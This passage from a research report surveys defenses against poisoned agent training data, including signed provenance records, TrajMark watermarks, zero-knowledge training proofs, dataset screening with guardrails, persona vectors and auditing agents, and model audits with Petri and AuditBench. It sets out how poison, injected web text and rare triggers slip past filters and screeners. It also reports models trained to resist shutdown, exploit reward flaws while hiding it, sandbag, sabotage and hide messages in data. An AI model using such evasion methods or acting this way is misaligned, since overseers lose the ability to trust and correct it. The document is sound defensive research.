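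If an intruder swaps trajectory 212 for a poisoned version, the laboratory can recompute the 400 hashes before training and find that the root no longer matches the signed one. Comparing the hash trees then identifies the altered file. The same check detects a 401st trajectory added after the laboratory signed the root. If an engineer adds one earlier, the log shows when it was added and whose key signed it.

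Checking hashes doesn't reveal a missing review, so the training software has to enforce a rule, for instance by refusing any trajectory without a reviewer's signature on its current hash. Trajectory 212 would fail this rule once the engineer removed the access key, because the reviewer signed the earlier version. It would need a second review even if the edit was harmless.

A log can also help against a reviewer who shapes a dataset by rejecting good work, but only if it contains every trajectory that contractors submitted. An auditor needs the rejected trajectories to compare with the accepted ones.

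All these checks depend on keeping the signing key secret. An intruder who steals the laboratory's key can sign a new root, and an auditor can then detect the change only by comparing it with a copy of the old root held elsewhere. The attacker in the Cursor case moved from one service to the next using credentials found along the way, so a signing key stored beside the dataset would add little protection.

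### Harm that leaves every signature valid

If a contractor writes a poisoned trajectory and signs it under their own name, the provenance record is genuine. If the reviewer misses the problem, every hash and signature will still be correct. The record becomes useful only after someone discovers the poison by other means and can use it to find the contractor's other work.

A poisoned web page gets through in the same way. The environment snapshot proves that the teacher read the attacker's text, and the trajectory accurately records what the teacher did next. The saved page is good evidence for an investigator, since the attacker may have cleaned up the live version by then, but the laboratory gets no warning from it before training.

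Side effects arise without any false or hostile entry. Each of the old bird names that changed GPT-4.1's behavior could have had a flawless record, with an honest contributor and a careful reviewer, because no single example was at fault. For subliminal learning, a record of the teacher, the model that generated the data, is at least a useful warning when it shows that teacher and student share starting parameters. This works only if the record is true, and a contractor who secretly used a chatbot won't list it.

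### Protecting the recording itself

A hash protects a trajectory only against edits made after the hash is computed. Whoever runs the agent can edit the trajectory before then, and current recording systems appear to do little to prevent this. Wang and colleagues found no signing, tamper evidence or attestation in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. As described, these systems write to a log that the operator could later edit, cut short or reorder. Such a log is adequate for a developer debugging their own agent, but an outside auditor can't rely on it. The survey covered a curated selection of systems and didn't test them, so better-protected ones may exist.

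Attested execution could close part of the gap by running the recording software in a secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key anchored in the hardware, so an outsider can check which program ran. If that program was approved and signed each step as it happened, the operator could no longer rewrite the trajectory unnoticed.

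In a related use, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) put the software that monitors training and selects the examples in an enclave, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. An agent's tools and websites would mostly run outside the enclave, so it could verify what text arrived but not who wrote it.

Provenance records can also conflict with confidentiality, because a trajectory may contain customer records or passwords that an auditor shouldn't see. Wang and colleagues suggest that attesting only to a trajectory's structure (its steps and their order) might be enough to detect deletions and reordering. This would be a weak defense against poisoning, since a poisoned trajectory can have the same steps in the same order and differ in a few words.

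#### TrajMark: marks inside the agent's actions

Some released trajectories have no signature. For these, *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hides evidence of provenance in a coding agent's actions. Its software sits between the agent and its tools and adds two kinds of mark while the agent works.

One method identifies who ran the agent. When the agent tries to read a file, the software sometimes substitutes a different command that reads the same file. A secret key determines which files this applies to and which command the software substitutes. Across a batch of trajectories, these choices encode a six-bit number, which is enough to distinguish 64 deployments.

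The other mark detects edits. The software divides the trajectory into segments, which usually end when the agent changes code or runs a test. It summarizes each segment and computes a keyed hash d_k of the summary. It then makes the agent perform one extra, harmless read, chosen from twelve types:

$$\text{type of read} = d_k \bmod 12$$

A verifier with the key repeats the calculation. If an edit to the segment has changed the summary, the extra read will be of the wrong type about 11 times in 12. Another read covers each pair of segments, so both checks miss a simple edit to one segment only about 1 time in 144.

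Zeng and colleagues tested three coding agents with three models each, on three lists of 50 tasks. They recovered the right identifier from all 27 batches and detected between 95.5% and 100% of the eligible single edits, depending on the agent and model. The system is less precise at locating edits. In tests that changed one random action, 95.8% of the changes lay within a flagged region. But the typical region was 15 actions long in trajectories that averaged about 41, so an investigator would still have to read more than a third of the run.

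In SWE-agent, one of the three, the edit-detecting marks added about seven actions per run, a 22% increase. Across all conditions, the agents' success rate barely changed, at 26.9% with the marks and 26.3% without.

For training data, the main weakness is that the summary omits tool results, the agent's reasoning and the full text of commands. It covers only how many reads of each type the agent made, and the order and target files of its code changes and tests. Someone could therefore add a trigger to a tool result without affecting any mark. The key is also shared, so anyone who can verify a mark can forge one, and the system does not protect against a dishonest operator. Zeng and colleagues prefer signed logs where they are available.

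A student trained on marked trajectories might also learn to make the extra reads. An earlier scheme, ActHook, uses this kind of inheritance deliberately. To show that an agent learned from trajectory data, it puts a secretly activated behavior into the data and later looks for that behavior in the agent, a technique that closely resembles a backdoor.

### Proving what a model trained on

A signed dataset doesn't show that a laboratory actually used it. An engineer could sign 400 clean trajectories and train on 404. Akgül and colleagues address this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Their method has four steps:

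1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules, including the learning rate, along with the root of a hash tree over the dataset.
2. For each update, software proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the new parameters follow from them under the published rules.
3. Each proof contains a hash of the model before and after the update, so the proofs form a chain without gaps.
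4. The software combines them into one proof that anyone can check against the published hashes.

An unlisted example or a secretly raised learning rate would make the proof fail. When the team deliberately spiked the learning rate, the proof failed immediately. The rules can also cap the share of examples from a category, and the proof shows, without revealing the examples, that training respected the cap. The experiments capped topics such as medicine, but a developer could also cap each contributor's share, so that no one person supplies more than, say, 1% of the data.

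| Setting | Seconds to prove one update |
|---|---|
| LoRA rank 8, 2,048 tokens per example | 16.8 |
| The same, with the choice of examples hidden | 17.9 |
| LoRA rank 16, 2,048 tokens | 31.2 |
| LoRA rank 8, 4,096 tokens | 40.0 |

The final proof is about 4 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds. The method has to approximate some of the model's arithmetic, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

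Training on a small dataset takes few updates, so there is much less to prove. With 64 examples per update, 400 trajectories make seven updates per pass, or 35 over five passes. At 16.8 seconds each, the proofs would take about ten minutes. Real trajectories are much longer, though. LIMI's average 42,400 tokens, and doubling the length made the proofs 2.4 times slower. If that trend continued, each update would take about 12 minutes to prove and the whole run about seven hours. This is a rough extrapolation from two lengths, and it ignores memory. Larger models also require more computation to prove, so one as large as GLM-4.5 could require far more.

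The method is practical mainly for LoRA and similar add-ons, because proving an update to all of a model's parameters still takes too much computation. Poisoning worked much better with LoRA in experiments by Sun and colleagues, so a developer who switches to LoRA to get a proof could be making the model easier to poison.

With a dataset this small, an auditor who is allowed to see the data can more simply repeat the training and compare the results. Two correct runs of the same training may not match exactly, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. Zero-knowledge proofs are more valuable when the data must stay secret.

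Other methods give weaker evidence. In proof of learning, the trainer keeps a log of the model's intermediate states, but Akgül and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer can select or manipulate its contents. They also cite research showing that tests on a finished model can't reliably establish whether a particular record was in its training data. A commitment made before training avoids both problems. But it doesn't verify the quality of the data, so a model trained on 400 committed trajectories would get a valid proof even if two of them were poisoned.

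### Records of delivery

When a laboratory buys trajectories, it may later disagree with the vendor about what was delivered. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) proposes delivery records that both sides sign. The vendor registers the dataset's hash, and the customer signs for the copy it receives. The customer then registers a hash of each model it trains on the data, linked to the delivery. Oda designed the system for regular deliveries, such as sensor readings. It stops the next delivery if the customer hasn't reported any use within an agreed time.

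The records sit on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers maintain. Preparing, delivering, using and passing on one dataset costs about $13 in fees on Ethereum, or $0.13 on a cheaper network built on top of it, at the prices Oda assumed. A vendor with one customer doesn't need a blockchain, since both can keep a copy of the signed receipt. Oda notes that an audited database would also work.

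Attestream also gives each customer a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to the customer who received it. Text copies differ in word choices, such as synonyms. In a simulation with 50 customers, an excerpt with 40 of these choices was enough to identify the right customer 94% of the time, even when paraphrasing had a 20% chance of changing each choice. After a theft like the one at Mercor, this could help establish whose copy leaked. But the vendor would have to alter trajectories after the reviewer approved them, so each customer's copy would need its own signed edit.

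The link from dataset to model is the weakest part, because a customer can register the hash of a meaningless file and claim it is a model. Oda acknowledges this and suggests adding cryptographic proofs of training.

### Official guidance and actual use

Government advice already covers most of the record for trajectory 212. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends hashing stored and transmitted data and keeping a signed, append-only log of changes. It also recommends that organizations sign the original dataset and that each person who changes it sign the revision. The advice explicitly covers fine-tuning data and recommends quantum-resistant signatures.

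The guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance considerably, because a vendor who never checked for poisoned data could sign in good faith. NSA also states that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't alone show whether the content is true.

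A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems. They include a signature by the list's author, a hash of the model and a description of its lineage, such as the models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training on the outputs of another model, called the teacher). An author who completed the list honestly would therefore name any teacher model. The elements also cover where datasets came from and how sensitive they are, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

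A list of this kind describes whole datasets, so 400 trajectories might share a single entry. A customer could learn from it that the set exists and who made it, but not that someone had edited trajectory 212. Including the root of the hash tree would link the list to the detailed record with almost no extra work.

Neither document requires anyone to keep these records. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its elements are not mandatory, and the 2025 guidance consists of recommended practices. There is little evidence of actual use. The most direct evidence is the survey by Wang and colleagues, which found no reports of tamper-evident traces even in systems built to record agents. The more ambitious methods are still research prototypes. Oda measured Attestream on a local test network, and Akgül and colleagues tested their proofs on ordinary instruction data rather than agent trajectories.

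## Can a dangerous dataset be recognized before training?

Screening a dataset before training works well against crude poisoning but poorly against poisoned data that looks ordinary. In one set of tests, a word count and a language-model judge each found every example that contained an attacker's odd keyword, but they found at most 6% of examples that were poisoned more subtly. Valid signatures can't show that data is harmless, so someone still has to examine the content.

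### Reading every trajectory

One person could read all of LIMI in about a month. Its 78 trajectories come to about 3.3 million tokens, and English text has roughly 0.75 words per token. At 250 words a minute, the reading time is

$$\frac{3{,}300{,}000 \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} \approx 165 \text{ hours}$$

or about four 40-hour weeks. Code and logs take longer to read than prose, so the real figure is probably higher. Larger sets quickly become impractical. The 1,170 trajectories in *IdeaTrail* (2026), which record agents developing scientific ideas, contain 92 million tokens of text. The same reader would need about 4,600 hours for them, or more than two working years.

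The agent did not write most of this text. In the 9,076 agent trajectories that *SoFT* (2026) describes, the student learns to imitate 7.3 million of the 53.6 million tokens, or 14%. If LIMI had the same share, reading only that part of LIMI would take about 22 hours. LIMI's share is probably higher, because the *SoFT* trajectories leave out the teacher's reasoning.

Someone who reads only the agent's part would see a suspicious command, such as a call that sends customer data to an unfamiliar address, but not the text that prompted it. Opening the preceding tool result whenever a command looks odd is a sensible way to look for a planted action, but it wouldn't reveal a problem that lies in what all the examples have in common.

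Reading a random sample saves a lot of time in a large set but not in a small one. The table shows how many trajectories a reader has to draw for a 95% chance of including at least one that is poisoned.

| Poisoned trajectories | Sample needed | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 4,000 | about 120 | 3% |
| 4 of 400 | about 210 | 53% |
| 2 of 350 | about 270 | 78% |

The first row is close to the τ-Bench attack, and the last row is close to the shopping agent in *Pick Your Poison*. All three figures hold only if the person reading the data recognizes a poisoned trajectory on sight, which may be the harder part.

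### Safety classifiers

A guardrail model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies mostly use guardrails to check live conversations, but a developer can also run one over a dataset. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models on data they had poisoned directly to make agents leak user details.

| Guardrail | Web: poisoned flagged (%) | Web: clean flagged (%) | τ-Bench: poisoned flagged (%) | τ-Bench: clean flagged (%) |
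|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46 | 9.32 | 7.8 | 51.8 |

On the web data, AprielGuard flagged poisoned examples about five times as often as clean ones, but it missed 97% of the poisoned examples. In every other comparison, the guardrail flagged poisoned and clean data at similar rates or flagged clean data more often.

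GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest true positive rate on τ-Bench, but using it there would do more harm than good. At these rates, if 100 of 4,000 trajectories were poisoned, the guardrail would flag about 8 of them and 2,020 of the 3,900 clean ones. A reviewer would have to read about 250 flagged trajectories for each poisoned one they found. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 92 poisoned trajectories among 1,972, raising their share from 2.5% to 4.7%.

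The false alarms occur because customers in τ-Bench give their addresses and card numbers, and this guardrail flags personal data wherever it appears.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the general failure on guardrails that check inputs and outputs in isolation. A support agent may have good reason to send a customer's details to another server. Whether the call is a leak depends on which server receives the details and whether the task required sending them.

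A check written for the particular task might therefore do better. A developer could list every outside address in the recorded tool calls and ask whether each one belongs there. This could expose a leak to an attacker's server, but not one through an approved email tool, an alternative that Boisvert and colleagues mention. They screened the data only with general-purpose guardrails, so their results don't show that all screening of agent data fails.

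AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned data, where injected text on a web page had misled the teacher. It flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web examples and no clean ones. The recorded pages still contained the attacker's instructions, which probably made these examples easier to recognize. But Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged none of them. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text worked on those guardrails too, so an attacker can sometimes disable a screening model with the text it should detect.

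Removing everything AprielGuard flagged would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack, since 225 directly poisoned examples had some effect. But the near-perfect attack used 454, so it isn't clear how well 370 would work.

The τ-Bench result is more worrying. The best detector there, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged 20.8% of the 200 environment-poisoned trajectories and half of the clean ones. That would leave 158 poisoned trajectories in the dataset, and 100 had been enough for a direct attack. The scoring somewhat understates the detector's performance, because a flag counted only if it was on the step with the injected text, and many flags were on a card number instead. Discarding every flagged trajectory would have removed more of the poisoned ones, but also half of the clean ones.

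### Outlier tests and language-model judges

Guardrails screen for kinds of harm that their developers anticipated, while outlier tests screen for anything unusual. A word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flags examples containing words that are overrepresented in the suspect dataset. An embedding test converts each example into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then flags those far from the rest. A general language model can also judge each example, with or without a description of the suspected attack.

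Draganov and colleagues first checked the word test and the judge on poisoning from earlier research.

| Poisoned data | Did the defender know the attack? | Found by word test | Found by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd inserted word | No | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless facts that match Hitler's biography | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Questions about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Two sets of multiple-choice answers with a hidden code | Yes | Not tested | 100% |

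The uninformed judge also flagged 6% of the clean examples in the first dataset, but false alarms were at or near zero in the other tests. So these filters are worth running, particularly against an attacker who inserts a strange keyword. The Hitler and dishes results are also encouraging for datasets whose examples are each harmless on their own, but the defenders knew in advance what each dataset would teach. A developer worried about an unknown side effect wouldn't know that.

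The same defenses failed on four datasets that Draganov and colleagues built to pass on a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. The word test flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the examples, reacting to irrelevant features such as code formatting. The uninformed judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean set, and it picked out examples that seemed misaligned for other reasons. Even a judge given the target and an explanation of the attack flagged only 1.4% to 5.8%.

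Filtering also weakened the effect only slightly. When the team removed a random 10% of the data as a control, GPT-4.1 students named the planted favorite in 33% to 80% of answers, depending on the target. When the informed judge filtered the data instead, the range was 22% to 66%. Having another model reword every answer helped somewhat more, but the range was still 8% to 60%.

Four embedding tests did no better. Students trained on the data that remained after filtering named the favorite in 30% to 82% of answers. The team even trained a classifier on examples of the four poisons, which no real defender would have. It identified the right class about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five. Filtering with this classifier eliminated one of the four preferences and left the other three at 34% to 56%.

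Draganov and colleagues conclude that their attack survived 11 data-level defenses. One of the 11 was random removal, which was never meant to work, so they tested ten real defenses.

Two features of the experiment also favored the attack. First, the data had already passed through similar filters before the defenders saw it, which partly explains the low detection rates. A careful attacker could filter data the same way, so this doesn't make the threat unrealistic. Second, every example in these datasets was poisoned. This matters more for the embedding tests, which look for a minority that differs from the majority and here had no clean majority to compare against. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect four bad trajectories among 400.

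It is also unclear whether human reviewers could notice a pattern that the automatic filters missed. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test human review.

### Can people predict a side effect from the data?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a different kind of data in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to find datasets that read like normal training material but change a model's behavior in an unrelated area. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 short question-and-answer pairs each, covering eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

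The team then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviors a dataset would cause. They saw ten examples and could open the rest. Four failed a check with an obvious dataset, which left 168 guesses from 21 people on 64 datasets. Their guesses were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86% of the time.

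Chance is as high as 50% because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviors, and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct. They had originally planned to count only the behavior that the search had aimed for, but changed the rule after the study, when they discovered the overlap. The table gives scores under both rules and, for comparison, includes the strategy of answering "resisting shutdown" every time.

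| Who guessed | Any behavior the dataset caused | Only the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The last row changes how to read the headline result, because 67% of the datasets in the study made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Someone could have beaten the researchers by answering "resisting shutdown" every time, without reading any data. Much of the frontier model's score also came from this answer, which it usually gave when it missed the intended behavior. The original scoring is therefore better evidence that the frontier model could detect something in the data, since it scored more than four times the chance rate there.

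The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a professional reviewer would take longer. They opened more than the ten default examples in 35% of trials. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. They scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that were easiest for automatic auditors, but only 5 points above chance on the hardest.

Because real reviewers don't get a list of eight possible answers, Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and write down four possible side effects. For 19% of the collection, none of the four resembled the intended behavior. The experiment couldn't measure a false positive rate because every dataset in the collection had a side effect. A model that lists four possible side effects for any dataset will sometimes be right, but a developer would also have to investigate the ones it lists for harmless datasets.

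The collection also came from a search that favored datasets that language models rated as natural and whose effects they had trouble predicting, so accidental side effects may be easier to foresee. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the team retrained on the same data. All the examples are single questions and answers, so none shows an agent using tools.

A good enough method should be able to detect many of these side effects before training, because they depend largely on the data and not on the particular model. Ye and colleagues found all the datasets by training one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and then trained five other models on them. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. Among the datasets whose side effects no automatic auditor had predicted, the share was 53%.

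### Screening with the model's internals

Reading a dataset shows what it looks like to a person or another model, while interpretability methods examine what happens inside the model that will be trained on it. Most of these methods start from directions in the model's activations.

#### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. To find one, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and used them to score training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for a prompt x with recorded response y as

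$$s(x, y) = v^{\top}\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

Here v is the persona vector, a(…) is the model's activations on a prompt and response, and y′ is the response the model would give before training. Suppose a recorded answer measures 3.1 along the evil direction and the model's own answer measures 0.4. The score is the difference, 2.7, which suggests that training on this example would push the model toward the trait. If the model's own answer already measured 3.0, the score would be 0.1 and training on it would change the model little.

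A faster version scores only the recorded response and leaves out the model's own. Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for 1,000 examples with this version and 142 seconds with the full one. Neither requires fine-tuning first.

To test the scores, they built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed the highest-scoring examples, trained a model on the rest and measured how evil its answers were. The vector scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behavior they cause. On the mathematics problems, the fast version sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. This makes sense, since wrong solutions don't resemble evil behavior, but it means the method is weakest for the side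 effects that a reader would also miss.

The screening did better on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fast version rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. The differences in score are small in absolute terms.

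An auditor has to choose a trait before computing its vector. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, an online essay, points out the same limitation in another 2026 method, which can predict that a dataset will make a model fond of some animal only if the auditor already knows to ask about animals. An auditor could keep vectors for a few dozen worrying traits and score every dataset against all of them, but a leak that depends on a trigger may not correspond to any of those traits.

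Long trajectories are another difficulty. If the score averages over a whole trajectory, one bad step among a hundred could barely change it. Scoring each action separately might avoid this, but Kowal and colleagues tested only ordinary question-and-answer data.

#### Searching without naming a trait

The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require choosing a trait in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognizable idea, such as refusing a request or writing in bold type.

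Their method is for preference data and compares the preferred response in each pair with the rejected one. The software records which features are active in each response, groups related features, and groups examples whose responses cover similar topics. It then calculates

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

where u_{i,m} measures how much more often feature group m appears in the preferred response than in the rejected response of example i, and B_k is one group of examples. A large positive value means that the data rewards this kind of response especially strongly on this topic. Subtracting the average for the other examples removes general differences, for instance if preferred responses are longer everywhere. A language model then describes the groups in words so that a person can look through them.

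Goodfire applied this to Dolci, an open preference dataset, before training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The company's *predictive data debugging* describes the problem as finding out which of 260,000 preference pairs caused a bad result.

The screen found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. It also found rarer problems, such as flattering answers to speculative physics questions and links to help pages on sensitive topics. Almost all of the links turned out to be invented. After training, the model refused fewer harmful requests, and the rarer behaviors also became more common.

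Across feature groups, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's responses changed (an R² of 0.9). For particular kinds of prompts, they explained only 58%. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the drop to small groups, many of which make up only about 0.1% of the data. In a set of 260,000 pairs, 0.1% is still 260 examples, more than three times as many as in all of LIMI.

This is the strongest result for any screening method on real data, because nobody had planted the problems it found. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 90% measures how well the method predicts changes on prompts from the same dataset. It doesn't measure whether the method would predict a side effect as unexpected as the one from the old bird names.

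Agent datasets usually contain only the recorded actions, with no rejected alternatives to compare. Bhalla and colleagues built a version of their method for data without pairs, and it found a large cluster of questionable fan fiction in the data for an earlier training stage. A related search in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found an accidental backdoor in Tulu-3, another open collection. Mathematics prompts in a certain format made the trained model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. The phrase is harmless, but its discovery shows that a screen can find a link between a cue and a response without knowing either in advance. A dataset of 78 trajectories may have too few examples to tell such a link from a coincidence.

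### Agents that audit a fine-tuning job

An auditing agent combines several of these checks. It is a language model that uses tools to inspect a dataset and decides what to look at next. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes one built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10.

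The test covered eight attacks and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. All eight attack datasets had passed OpenAI's ordinary checks. Some taught the model a cipher in which it would answer dangerous requests, one hid bad examples in a set that was 99% normal, and one used number lists from a misaligned teacher model.

Given only the dataset, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at a rate of 5%. These false positive rates apply to whole datasets, so they are more tolerable than the same rates would be for a guardrail. At a 5% rate, a developer who screens 20 harmless datasets a year would face about one unnecessary investigation, rather than thousands of flagged trajectories. The results at 1% are fragile, though, because each setup had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a single false alarm makes up the whole 1%.

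The agent worked out some attacks from the examples alone. It learned ciphers, picked out a trigger and recognized instructions meant to make the model obey any request. By default it opened one example at a time and stopped after about 20 steps, so it could easily miss a few bad examples in a large set. It found them when other copies of a model first summarized the whole dataset in pieces. The number lists were the hardest to detect.

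Some of the false alarms were understandable. One harmless job taught the model Kashmiri, after which it sometimes answered dangerous requests instead of refusing them, though the answers were of little use. Another job's data included insecure code for teaching purposes. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm, so an auditor that reports this isn't entirely wrong.

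An attacker could also target the auditor, for example by adding training examples that say the dataset is safe. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. This risk seems real, at least for smaller models, because some guardrails missed the injected web text.

The agent's best results required access to the trained model as well as the data. Only the first row of the table describes an audit that a developer could finish before training.

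| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | Attacks detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Original and trained models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset and both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test of harmful requests that the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless, because most of the attacks appear only in response to particular prompts. With the data, the agent could work out what to ask. For example, it could read a few coded examples, write a dangerous request in the same code and see whether the trained model answered. Detection also improved when a second agent reviewed ten separate audits that had used the dataset and both models. It detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one audit.

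## Can tests of the trained model reveal what the data put there?

Tests of a trained model can reveal a behavior that shows up in ordinary answers, but they often miss one that appears only after a cue. When researchers hide a behavior in a model, the best general tools find it in a little under 60% of investigations. An auditor who also has the clean original model or the training data can often do better.

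### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

A benchmark is a sample of inputs, and a backdoor does nothing unless one of them contains its trigger. If the trigger occurs once in every n inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in k independent tests is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

For a 95% chance of including a cue that occurs once in n inputs, the number of tests, k, has to be about 3n. A cue that occurs once in 10,000 inputs therefore takes about 30,000 tests, and one that occurs once in a million takes about three million. The 115 shop tasks that Boisvert and colleagues used from τ-Bench would have a 1.1% chance of including the one-in-10,000 cue. They would reach a 95% chance only for cues that appear in at least one task in 39.

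An attacker can easily choose a rarer phrase. A sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possibilities, so random testing would practically never produce it. The attacker, however, can put the phrase on a page that the agent will read.

Triggers in natural wording are easier to plant, but an auditor is also more likely to hit one by chance, because ordinary text is more likely to contain it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, which gives an auditor more than one target. The researchers chose those words, however, so the result doesn't show how often random text would set off a backdoor.

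An agent can look normal even in a test that includes the trigger if the test scores only task completion, because the agent can leak data and still complete the task. The tester also has to check the tool calls.

### Interrogating the model

An auditor who can only talk to a model can automate the questioning with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed instruction, and an auditor model acts it out with the target model. According to Anthropic, the auditor model can send messages, set the target's standing instructions, invent tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try something else. Software then picks out the most interesting transcripts for people to read.

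Anthropic reports that Petri's first test, which used 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and transferred the tool to an independent nonprofit in May. Anthropic says Petri can now also run a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use.

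Petri's auditor model invents tool results, which makes Petri suitable for testing agents, whose triggers may be in a web page or a file. But a planted phrase appears in those results only if the auditor happens to write it.

Draganov and colleagues tested Petri on models with a hidden fondness for a politician, and its scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models. Asking direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A language-model judge flagged something as off in 100% of these evaluations, compared with 30% for the clean model. The team also tried prefilled answers, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues. An opening such as "My loyalty is to" can bring out something that wouldn't otherwise appear in the model's replies, but the results were mixed. Both methods worked much less well when the preference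 appeared only with a trigger.

Interrogation is more reliable when the model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the team had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The team had not trained the sabotaging models to conceal their behavior, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

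### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an auditing game, one team hides a behavior in a model and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A later game used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and chat access was not enough to identify them.

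A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. One behavior is itself a form of data poisoning, in which the model hides messages in its output when the context indicates that it is writing training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained every model not to disclose its hidden behavior.

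The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model using one extra tool and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
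| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0 |

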